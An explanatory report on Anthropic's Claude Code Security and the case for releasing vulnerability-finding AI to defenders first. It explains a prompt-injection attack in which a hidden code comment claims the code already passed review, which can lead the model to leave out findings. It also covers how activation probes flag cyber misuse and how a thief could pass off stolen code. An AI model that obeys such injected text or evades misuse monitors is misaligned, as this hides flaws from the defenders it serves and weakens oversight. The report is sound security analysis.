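# Claude Code Security: Anthropic's February 2026 Preview and Its Case for Equipping Defenders First

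## What Anthropic released and how it scans code

Claude Code Security searches a company's software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, and drafts repairs for a person to approve. Anthropic, the American AI company behind the Claude models, opened it on 20 February 2026 as a limited research preview, an early release to approved applicants. It runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic renamed it Claude Security when the public beta began on 30 April 2026. By December, a model from the more capable Claude Mythos line did the scanning, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Security*.

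Anthropic's launch announcement, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), said that companies have too many vulnerabilities and too few people to fix them. It said existing tools mostly look for known patterns, so finding subtler flaws takes skilled researchers, whose backlogs keep growing. Anthropic acknowledged that attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders quickly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*, called it the company's first product for helping security teams keep up with the large number of bugs. Cybersecurity shares fell the same day.

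### What the older tools miss

Static analysis checks source code without running it, usually by matching it against rules for known flaws. A rule might flag a password written in plain text or a call to an outdated encryption routine. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes that the method uses few resources, gives the same result every time and covers parts of a program that no test runs. But the rules also flag harmless code and miss flaws that only a particular input exposes.

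Anthropic singled out flaws in business logic and access control. For example, an online shop's refund page might never check that an order belongs to the customer requesting the refund. Each line of the page can be ordinary code, because the flaw is a missing check. A general-purpose rule cannot encode what this particular shop intended.

A fuzzer feeds a running program large numbers of random or mutated inputs and watches for crashes. This finds many bugs that static rules miss, but not bugs like the one in the refund page, which would pay the wrong person without crashing. Fuzzers also seldom reach code that runs only when many conditions are met, because random inputs rarely satisfy all of them at once.

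### From repository to patch

A scan starts when a team connects a repository, which holds a project's code and its change history. The model reads the code, works out how the components interact and traces how data moves between them. On the refund page, it would follow the order number from the web request to the database lookup and on to the payment. It would then report that nothing along that path checks whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

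Claude then re-examines each result and tries to prove or disprove it. Findings that pass this check appear on a dashboard with a severity rating, for how much harm the flaw could do, and a confidence rating, which Anthropic added because flaws are often hard to confirm from source code alone. The tool suggests a patch, but the code doesn't change unless a developer reviews and approves it.

The approval step matters because models can write convincing patches that don't fully repair the flaw. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to repair six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. Both had a low rate of complete fixes. Their patches often closed some vulnerable paths but left others open, or changed how the application behaved. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*,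 reported that AI patches can stop a crash without fixing the bug, so a reviewer who checks only that the crash is gone may approve a patch that leaves the flaw in place.

### Why the findings need a second check

The re-examination is necessary because most things that look like vulnerabilities are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first pass produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are real, and a check passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 90 real candidates and 90 false ones, which raises the real share from 10% to 50%. The same arithmetic applies to any scanner.

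| Stage (invented numbers) | Real flaws | False positives | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one check | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After a second check with independent errors | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| After a second check with the same errors | 90 | 90 | 50% |

One check cuts the share of false alarms in the list from nine-tenths to half, but it also discards ten real flaws that no analyst will ever see. A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but adds nothing if it makes the same ones.

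A model that checks its own work may well repeat its mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect on questions about medical images rather than code. Six models judged answers known to be wrong, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used material closer to software, 30 code modules, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. The mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come mostly from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Neither experiment involved Claude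 Code Security, and Anthropic gave no error rates for its own check at launch, so customers could not have filled in the table with real figures.

### The study behind "over 500 vulnerabilities"

As evidence of what the tool could do, Anthropic cited over 500 vulnerabilities that its team had found in open-source software with Claude Opus 4.6. The figure comes from a study by Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, which Anthropic published on 5 February 2026, the day it released the model. These researchers belong to the Frontier Red Team, a group of about 15 who test Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities.

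The team put Claude in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with current versions of open-source projects. Claude had ordinary utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them and no custom harness, a surrounding program that could steer it towards likely bugs. The researchers wanted to see what the model could do without specialized help.

Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. They chose these bugs because crashes often reveal them and standard tools detect many of those that do not cause a crash. Claude then removed duplicates and ranked the remaining findings. Anthropic's researchers validated each vulnerability in the first round and wrote the patches by hand, and outside researchers joined as the volume grew. A person had validated each of the 500-odd findings, according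 to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

Carlini and colleagues described three of the bugs. In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, fuzzing and reading the code directly failed to find a bug. Claude then went through the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. In OpenSC, a smart-card utility, Claude searched for operations that join pieces of text without checking that the result will fit, and found a vulnerable one in code that fuzzers rarely reached.

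The third bug, in a GIF library called CGIF, best shows what reading code can add. GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which builds a dictionary of pixel sequences and replaces each recurring sequence with a short code. CGIF relied on the compressed data being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true.

But LZW saves space only where something repeats. In an image of 1,000 one-byte (8-bit) pixels where no pair of neighbouring pixels recurs, the dictionary never helps, and every pixel needs its own code. Each code must represent one of 256 pixel values or one of two control signals, 258 possibilities in all. Eight bits can distinguish only 256, so each code needs at least 9, and the 1,000-byte image becomes at least 9,000 bits, or 1,125 bytes. The actual size is larger because the codes lengthen as the dictionary grows. In a longer image, the dictionary eventually fills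 up, and LZW adds a special "clear" code to the output and starts again. The compressed image can then overrun the memory that CGIF had set aside for it, which is called a buffer overflow. CGIF's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

Years of fuzzing could easily miss this overflow. Many fuzzers favor inputs that run new parts of a program, but the overflow depends on a very specific sequence of operations, and the same lines of code work correctly on almost every image. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could run every line and branch of CGIF and still not reveal the bug. Finding it required understanding how LZW works.

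### From memory bugs to business logic

CGIF is an impressive example, but it involves memory corruption, and Anthropic promoted Claude Code Security for finding flaws in business logic and access control. The researchers chose memory corruption because a machine can confirm it, whereas they noted that a program keeps working after a logic error. To confirm the refund flaw, someone has to know that only the buyer is entitled to the refund.

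The study still partly supports the product. In CGIF, the model spotted that the code relied on an assumption that was not always true. A missing ownership check also involves a bad assumption, so the skill of reading code plausibly carries over. But a crash confirmed the CGIF bug, and a missing ownership check produces no crash, so the product relies much more on Claude's judgement of its own findings.

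Anthropic was still studying how to find logic bugs in December. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Anthropic's Frontier Red Team compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. That result is mildly encouraging for Claude Code Security, which begins by reading the code, but it came more than nine months after the launch.

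The announcement also overstated the study's findings in a smaller way. Carlini and colleagues had written that *some* of the vulnerabilities had gone undetected for decades, but Anthropic described the whole set as "bugs that had gone undetected for decades". Goldman kept the qualifier in her report that day. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, repeated the unqualified claim. It also credited the discoveries to Claude Code Security, although the researchers had used the underlying model in a virtual machine. Anthropic's later product page, *Claude Security*, again applied the claim to only some of the bugs, with the words "including bugs that had survived decades".

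Readers of the study post could examine only three of the 500 bugs. The post also omitted the number of candidates that validation had rejected and any estimate of how many flaws the model had overlooked. It is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could find serious vulnerabilities, but it can't be used to estimate how many a customer's scan would miss.

### Tests of Claude-based scanning

Semgrep, which sells a competing scanner, ran the most relevant outside tests. For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), its researchers ran Claude Code with an older model, Sonnet 4, on 11 open-source web applications and reviewed every finding by hand. Of Claude's findings, 46 (14%) were real vulnerabilities. It did best on insecure direct object references, the category that includes the refund flaw, where 22% of its findings were correct. On SQL injection, in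 which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, 5% were correct.

So Claude was relatively strong roughly where Anthropic would later say it was, though even there nearly four in five of its reports were wrong. Semgrep's prompt may have increased the number of false reports, since it told the model that several vulnerabilities of the given type existed and asked it to find them all. The test also had no separate verification stage.

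It is also dated. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

In June 2026 Semgrep tested Claude Security itself, then running on Opus 4.8, on open-source code whose vulnerabilities its researchers had already catalogued. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) gives these results:

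| Method | Reports that were real | Known flaws found | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security (Opus 4.8) | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Opus 4.8 with a tuned prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| Semgrep's own product (Opus 4.8) | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

Semgrep built the benchmark and sells the tool that scored best, so the bottom row deserves some suspicion. The top two rows are more credible because neither method is a Semgrep product. Anthropic's verification stages cost far more than a well-written prompt and produced no visible gain in accuracy, though Semgrep had tuned that prompt for the task, which a customer might not manage. Even so, a tool that finds about one in eight known flaws cannot replace other checks. Semgrep attributed the missed flaws to poor coverage, saying that models assess code well once they examine it but, left alone, overlook most of the places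 worth checking.

An academic test suggests a milder version of the same weakness. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested a Claude Code agent on three classes of memory flaw. Depending on the class, 61% to 84% of the agent's reports were correct, and it found 44% to 68% of the flaws.

The most favourable result comes from Anthropic, which in October 2026 launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that is separate from Claude Security. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, across 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's bar for disclosure to the maintainers, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was false. Anthropic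 (2026) reported a similar result for its larger disclosure programme, in which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as real. That figure includes duplicates and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

These numbers suggest that false positives, the main weakness in 2025, were a much smaller problem by late 2026. They do not show that the February product performed well, because OSS Scanner used later and stronger models than Opus 4.6. Checking reported findings also does not measure how many flaws a scanner missed, and missed flaws were Claude Security's worst result in Semgrep's test.

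### Limits, and what the current version does about them

CSIS listed several weaknesses in the February tool. The most basic is that source code does not show the live environment. Many breaches come from configuration, login procedures or user behaviour, and a flaw that looks serious in the code may be harmless in practice. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of code that seems to let a user gain extra privileges, when an access boundary elsewhere in the system prevents it.

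Anthropic has since given teams a way to supply the missing context. Claude now drafts a threat model for each project, describing who might attack the software and how, and the team can correct it. The scanner uses this document to decide what to flag and how severely to rate it. The security director of Vanta, a customer, said that findings matched the company's priorities once it had added its own risk policy (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*). He also said the tool had found logic flaws that Vanta's other tools had missed. This is evidence for the central claim, but it is one customer's remark and comes without numbers. The scanner still does not observe the running system, and an out-of-date threat model will distort its results.

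CSIS also warned about wrong findings, a persistent problem with language models, and about the limited amount of code a model can take in at once. The better results from October are relevant to the first concern. As for the second, a project can now span eight repositories, although Anthropic advises customers with very large repositories to scan selected folders.

Results still vary between scans of the same code. In Semgrep's 2025 test, three identical runs on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings. Anthropic describes the variation as deliberate, because the model adapts its analysis on each run. A flaw that is missing from the next report may therefore still be in the code. The current version re-checks an open finding when the relevant code changes, and marks it fixed only if that check confirms the repair. It also scans new changes, which gives it more chances to catch flaws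 it missed.

Of the tool's limitations, prompt injection is the least convincingly addressed. An attacker hides text in a file, such as a comment saying that the code below has already passed a security review, and the model treats it as guidance. CSIS cited research in which such attacks on coding assistants frequently succeeded, and judged the danger greatest with untrusted code. Anthropic's help page describes no specific defence. Human approval offers some protection because developers can reject malicious patches, but they can't review findings that the hidden text caused the model to omit.

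## The case for giving defenders the capability first

Finding vulnerabilities is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both attack and defence. A company's security team can use a list of its flaws to repair them, and an intruder can use the same list to break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason its general models block most cyber work while vetted defenders get wider access.

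A defender-first policy gives defenders earlier or easier access to such a capability than others. Policy researchers call this differential access. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies the term to Project Glasswing. Through that programme, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its stronger Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

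Two simpler policies are open release and withholding. Open release gives the model to everyone, so attackers and defenders get it at the same time. Withholding keeps it inside the company, which denies it to attackers but leaves defenders without help if attackers get the capability elsewhere. Coordinated disclosure covers individual flaws rather than the tool that finds them. Whoever discovers a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic does this for the flaws it finds itself, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits it to reporting flaws at a pace maintainers can handle.

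### The argument in five premises

Anthropic did not lay out its case formally. Its February announcement, together with what Logan Graham, the head of the Frontier Red Team, told Goldman, amounts to this:

1. AI models now find serious flaws that other tools miss.
2. The same ability helps attackers.
3. Attackers will have it soon, whatever Anthropic does.
4. Defenders who move quickly can find and patch flaws first.
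5. A developer can arrange the release so that defenders gain more than attackers.

The case for giving defenders the capability first depends on attackers being able to get it without Anthropic. Otherwise, Anthropic could protect everyone by withholding it. The case also depends on defenders being able to repair flaws quickly, because a faster search would otherwise only lengthen their lists of unrepaired flaws. The announcement is least explicit about whether attackers could get the capability elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that attackers will use AI to find weaknesses "faster than ever", but not that they would do so even if Anthropic held back.

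### Serious flaws that other tools miss

The CGIF overflow supports this premise, since ordinary testing could easily miss it. The best evidence against the premise comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In November 2026 its maintainers assessed 45 vulnerabilities reported by Anthropic's OSS Scanner. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), they confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report got the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

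Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He also noted that curl had recently adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The penetration test in which 96 of 97 OSS Scanner findings were real covered only high- and critical-severity findings, whereas Anthropic's own analysis had rated 44 of the 45 curl reports as low severity. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict. They suggest that the premise holds reasonably well for flaws a model rates as serious, but poorly for the many it rates as minor.

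### What attackers gain

Attackers already use these models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found AI in use at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to doing the damage. The study does not establish that attackers were using Claude to discover new flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that the urgent problem is AI making familiar methods faster, cheaper and easier to use, and that defenders who fixate on AI-discovered zero-days (flaws still unknown to the maintainers) may prepare for the wrong threat.

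VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, raised a related doubt in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. But a successful defender-first policy would also produce a low figure, since maintainers heard about these flaws privately before attackers did. Without a comparison group, the count doesn't show whether the flaws were harmless or defenders reached them in time.

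### Would attackers get it anyway?

Google announced CodeMender and OpenAI announced Aardvark in October 2025, before Anthropic's February preview. Both are AI agents that find vulnerabilities and propose repairs. Neither company opened its tool to the public at launch, so these products did not themselves equip attackers, but they do show that at least two other developers had models good enough for the work.

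After Anthropic released its Mythos results, the security writer Schneier called it simply untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). He was criticizing Anthropic's publicity, but his claim supports the defender-first argument. If rival models are just as good, withholding Claude would have protected very little.

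The objection is that Anthropic is one of the companies supplying the capability. It released Opus 4.6 for general sale fifteen days before it opened Claude Code Security, and a developer that sells a capable model can't treat the spread of that capability as something it has no part in. If every developer releases because it expects its rivals to, the prediction that the capability will spread also comes true partly because developers acted on it.

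Anthropic's best reply is that if it alone had abstained, it would have delayed the spread of these capabilities by only a few months. IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. On that estimate, a Chinese model would have matched Opus 4.6 around September 2026 and Mythos Preview, the version given to Glasswing partners in April, around November. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic likewise expects such capabilities to be widely accessible "within months".

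Attack capability has spread beyond Anthropic. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. How much of this capability reaches criminals depends on how well companies' safeguards hold and on what developers release openly. The premise that the capability would spread was right, but "whatever Anthropic does" overstates it, because a few months' delay has value if defenders use the time.

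### Can defenders patch first?

Anthropic published its most encouraging result two weeks after the launch. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

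Claude reported its first flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had validated and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked the team to submit all its findings in bulk, and the team sent 112 reports after scanning nearly 6,000 files. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148.

The researchers also tested whether Claude could turn the flaws into working attacks. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, Claude succeeded with two flaws. Those attacks worked only because the test environment lacked some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox that contains a compromised page. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage for now because the model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but they did not expect the gap to last very long.

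Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because Mozilla has staff to handle the reports and the browser updates itself. Glasswing soon tested the premise on projects with fewer people. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that progress, once limited by how fast people could find flaws, now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them.

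Anthropic had by then disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 97 (6%). Among the 530 rated high or critical, maintainers had patched 75 (14%). Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why volunteers and small teams struggle to keep up. They have to understand the cause of each flaw, design a fix that breaks nothing else, test it on several platforms and coordinate the announcement. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

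An early count like this understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually patch, because many of the reports are new. Suppose a project receives 100 reports at the end of every week and patches each one eight weeks later. At the end of week ten, it has received 1,000 reports and patched only the 200 from the first two weeks, a patch rate of 20%, even though it will eventually patch every flaw.

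#### When the patch helps the attacker

In June, Anthropic's researchers published evidence that releasing a patch can start a race between attackers and users who still need to install it. An N-day is a vulnerability that maintainers have disclosed and patched but that remains wherever the patch is not installed. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out the flaw, which used to take skilled people weeks. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix.

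Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave several Claude models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, so an attacker with this model could have had the first exploit 18 days before the patched Firefox 148 came out.

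The team then tried 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without access to its source code. Mythos Preview produced eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of about $2,000 each. Meanwhile, Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of enrolled devices.

These tests covered only one part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, and a real attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless described the results as "N-hour" rather than N-day. Opus 4.6, the model behind the February preview, produced only one Firefox exploit, so stronger models were the main reason the advantage defenders had in March was shrinking.

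Once maintainers publish a fix, users who install it are safer, but those who don't may for a time be in more danger than before, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Hospitals and factories often remain exposed because they have to wait for a maintenance window. A company that runs its own web service faces much less risk, since it can repair the only running copy and outsiders usually can't see the code that changed. The case for giving defenders the capability first is therefore more convincing for a business scanning its private code than for a widely copied open-source library.

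#### The backlog

By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic blamed its limited human capacity to validate them. The dashboard that Anthropic updated on 2 November shows where findings were waiting:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
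| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

The share of candidates reviewed had dropped from about 21% to 17% in under a month. Anthropic had also reported fewer than a third as many reviewed findings as the firms had confirmed. Some confirmed findings were duplicates, but others were waiting for someone to handle them.

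Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported vulnerabilities, or 12.4%. That is twice the May rate, although more than half of the reports had by then gone out without outside review. Recent reports lower the rate but don't fully explain why it is low. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of that group in more than five months. The true maximum may be slightly higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

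VulnCheck was much harsher, comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. This comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix candidates that nobody has sent them. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and it is unclear why the dashboard lists 629. Anthropic had not responded to the critique when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported it.

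VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If correct, this would seriously weaken the argument for a head start, but it looks mistaken because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Flaws that someone else had already reported are counted separately, under withdrawn findings, which rose by only 174.

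OSS Scanner eases Anthropic's bottleneck by sending unreviewed reports to projects that volunteer for them, but someone still has to check them. Stenberg and the other curl maintainers worked through their 45 reports over several days. Some suggested patches were nearly right, but more often people had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

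Patch rates in open-source projects may also be a poor guide to patch rates among paying customers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July. Many partners were searching software they control, so they could assign their own engineers to the repairs, as Claude Code Security customers can. This is the best reason to expect higher patch rates among those customers. But the figure covers only discoveries, and Anthropic drew it from a survey of only some partners.

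### Can a release favour defenders?

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They usually have the complete source code, they are allowed to change it, and fixing a flaw once stops every attacker who would have used it. A developer releasing the capability can add to these advantages by choosing who gets access and watching for misuse. Graham told Goldman that Anthropic was investing in ways to detect malicious use, and that a dual-use capability should give defenders "a leg up".

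When Anthropic widened its partner programme, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of a Mythos-class model. Anthropic therefore had to rely mainly on choosing who could use these models.

Choosing the right users doesn't guarantee that they can act on what they learn. IAPS warns that attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders and face fewer barriers. A hospital must test a patch before installing it on medical equipment, while a criminal can run an exploit without testing it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* criticises the US government for focusing on restricting models when operators of critical infrastructure need tools, services and guidance to defend themselves.

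Anthropic has offered some of that help. Its Defender Advantage Fund provides $35 million in Claude credits to help secure open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, on top of $4 million in earlier donations to open-source security organisations. Credits pay for model time, but the shortage in the November figures was of people to do the checking and repairs. The donations and the on-site engineers Anthropic now offers infrastructure operators address that shortage more directly.

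### Who gains in the long run

CSIS expects neither side to gain a decisive advantage. AI helps both sides find flaws sooner, but it also helps companies write more software, which gives defenders more code to protect. In this view, tools like Claude Code Security speed up the contest without changing who is winning. Anthropic thinks attackers may gain in the short term but defenders will in the long term, and it hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

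The two views differ mainly over whether defenders can use up the supply of flaws. In another invented example, a program has 200 flaws that a model could find. If its maintainers fix 20 a month and new code adds 10, none are left after 20 months. If AI-assisted programming means new code adds 20 a month instead, the total never falls, however good the scanner is. Scanning code before release would reduce the number of new flaws, and a tool built into a programming assistant could help most at that stage. Stronger models also raise the total by finding flaws that earlier ones could not.

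So far, the slow pace of repair supports CSIS's more cautious view, at least for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) came close to conceding this on 8 October, when it launched a wider programme to support defenders. Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities, it wrote, but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

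## Who could use the tool, and on what code

Anthropic opened the February preview to customers on its Enterprise and Team plans, who had to apply. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for free, faster access. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude*, testers had to agree to scan only code that their company owned and to which it held "all necessary rights". They could not scan open-source projects or code owned by or licensed from others.

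### What the ownership rule covers

Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply but told testers not to scan open-source projects. It probably meant other people's projects, so that maintainers could scan their own. But a typical open-source project has many contributors, who usually keep the copyright in what they wrote. The rule required testers to own the code and have the right to scan it, and a maintainer may have that right without owning all of the code. Since October, maintainers have had a simpler option in Anthropic's OSS Scanner.

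Companies face a similar problem because most commercial software contains open-source libraries. Suppose an online shop's code includes a copy of CGIF, the GIF library with the overflow. By December, Anthropic's terms made an exception for open-source projects "included in your company's codebase(s)", so the shop could apparently scan its copy. The exception is sensible because a flaw in the library also affects the shop's code. But it weakens the rule, because an attacker with an account could add almost any open-source library to their own project and scan it.

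A contractor who scans a client's code breaks the rule even with the client's written permission, because the contractor's company doesn't own the code. The client could run the scan from its own account instead. The rule is looser for Anthropic's Claude Security plugin, a separate version that runs inside Claude Code. Anthropic tells plugin users to scan only code they own "or have permission to test", which would cover the contractor.

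Scanning stolen source code plainly breaks the rule, but it is not clear what would stop a thief from doing it. To connect a repository on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, an owner installs Anthropic's app and grants it access. For other hosts, the customer enters the repository's address and a token, which works like a password. These steps confirm that the customer has access to the repository, but not that they own the code. A thief could upload the stolen code to a new private repository and connect that. The plugin requires even less, since Anthropic says it works on any repository the user can copy.

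No published account of the tool describes Anthropic checking who owns the code, so it appears to rely on the customer's promise. An Enterprise customer has a contract and a billing record, and Anthropic does not offer Claude Security with zero data retention, under which it would keep none of the customer's data. Anthropic might therefore have evidence to examine if someone reported misuse. That should deter an established company from breaking its promise, but probably not a criminal using a hijacked account.

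### What the preview withheld from attackers

A developer can restrict a dual-use capability in three places:

- **The product:** only some customers can open a packaged service such as Claude Code Security.
- **The model:** safeguards block certain requests, or certain users, however they reach the model.
- **The output:** the model works out of the user's reach, and the user receives only a specific result, such as a list of flaws.

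Anthropic restricted the product in February, but Opus 4.6 had been on general sale since 5 February. An attacker could therefore have copied Carlini and colleagues' set-up before the preview opened.

Claude Code already had security review tools. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, from August 2025, introduced a command that searches a codebase for flaws and an automatic check on every pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. Both looked for authorisation flaws, among others, and were available to every Claude Code user. In one of Anthropic's internal tools, the automatic check caught a flaw that would have let an outsider run code on an employee's machine.

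The preview withheld the verification stages, the ratings, the suggested patches and the dashboard. An attacker has little use for a patch or a dashboard. Verification would have saved them some time on false positives, but its absence probably mattered little, since a tuned prompt did at least as well as the whole product in Semgrep's June test. That test used a later model and product version, so it is only indirect evidence about February. An attacker who could not write such a prompt would have lost more, though they could still have used the older reviewer.

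Anthropic said the tool would put the capability "squarely in the hands of defenders". The preview gave defenders a more convenient way to use Opus 4.6 and let participants work directly with Anthropic's team, but it withheld almost no capability from attackers. The preview makes more sense as a product trial, and Anthropic did say it wanted to refine the tool with its first users. By the end of April, hundreds of organisations had tried the tool, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026).

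### Detecting misuse inside the model

Anthropic's main protection against attackers in February was a safeguard on Opus 4.6 itself. Carlini and colleagues described new probes that detect cyber misuse. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is usually a small classifier that researchers train to distinguish the activations in harmful conversations from those in harmless ones. If the activations in a new conversation resemble those from a harmful one, such as a request to write ransomware, the probe flags the conversation.

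Probes suit a service with millions of users because the model already produces the activations, so checking them takes little extra computation. They may also be harder to fool than a filter that looks for suspicious words, since an attacker can reword a request more easily than change what the model has to compute to answer it.

When Opus 4.6 came out, the probes were meant to help Anthropic's staff find and respond to misuse. Carlini and colleagues said Anthropic might also start blocking malicious traffic in real time. They acknowledged that this would hinder legitimate research and some defensive work.

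That drawback is hard to avoid, because a probe measures what the model is doing, not whether the user is entitled to ask for it. For example, Claude has to do the same analysis to find that the refund page never checks who placed the order, whether the request comes from the shop's developer or from a thief with a copy of the code. Unless the thief says something revealing, a safeguard strict enough to stop the thief will also stop the developer.

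Anthropic's later rules partly avoid this problem by focusing on what people do with a flaw after finding it. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from mid-2026, sets out two categories of blocked work. "Prohibited use" has almost no defensive purpose and includes writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. Anthropic keeps these blocks in place even for members of its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals models with fewer cyber blocks. "High-risk dual use" includes exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools, and members can have those blocks lifted. Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved members.

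Anthropic's general models now block most cyber work, but customers can still use them to review code without joining the programme. An attacker can therefore present someone else's code as their own and ask for a review, but would have to do more of the remaining work without Claude.

### Can any filter keep attackers out?

*LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, a blog post responding to the study by Carlini and colleagues, argues that preventing misuse is "probably impossible". Even if Anthropic admitted only well-meaning users, attackers could use other companies' models or open ones, which anyone can download and run without a company watching. The blogger had tried a new coding model from Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, and found it "not bad".

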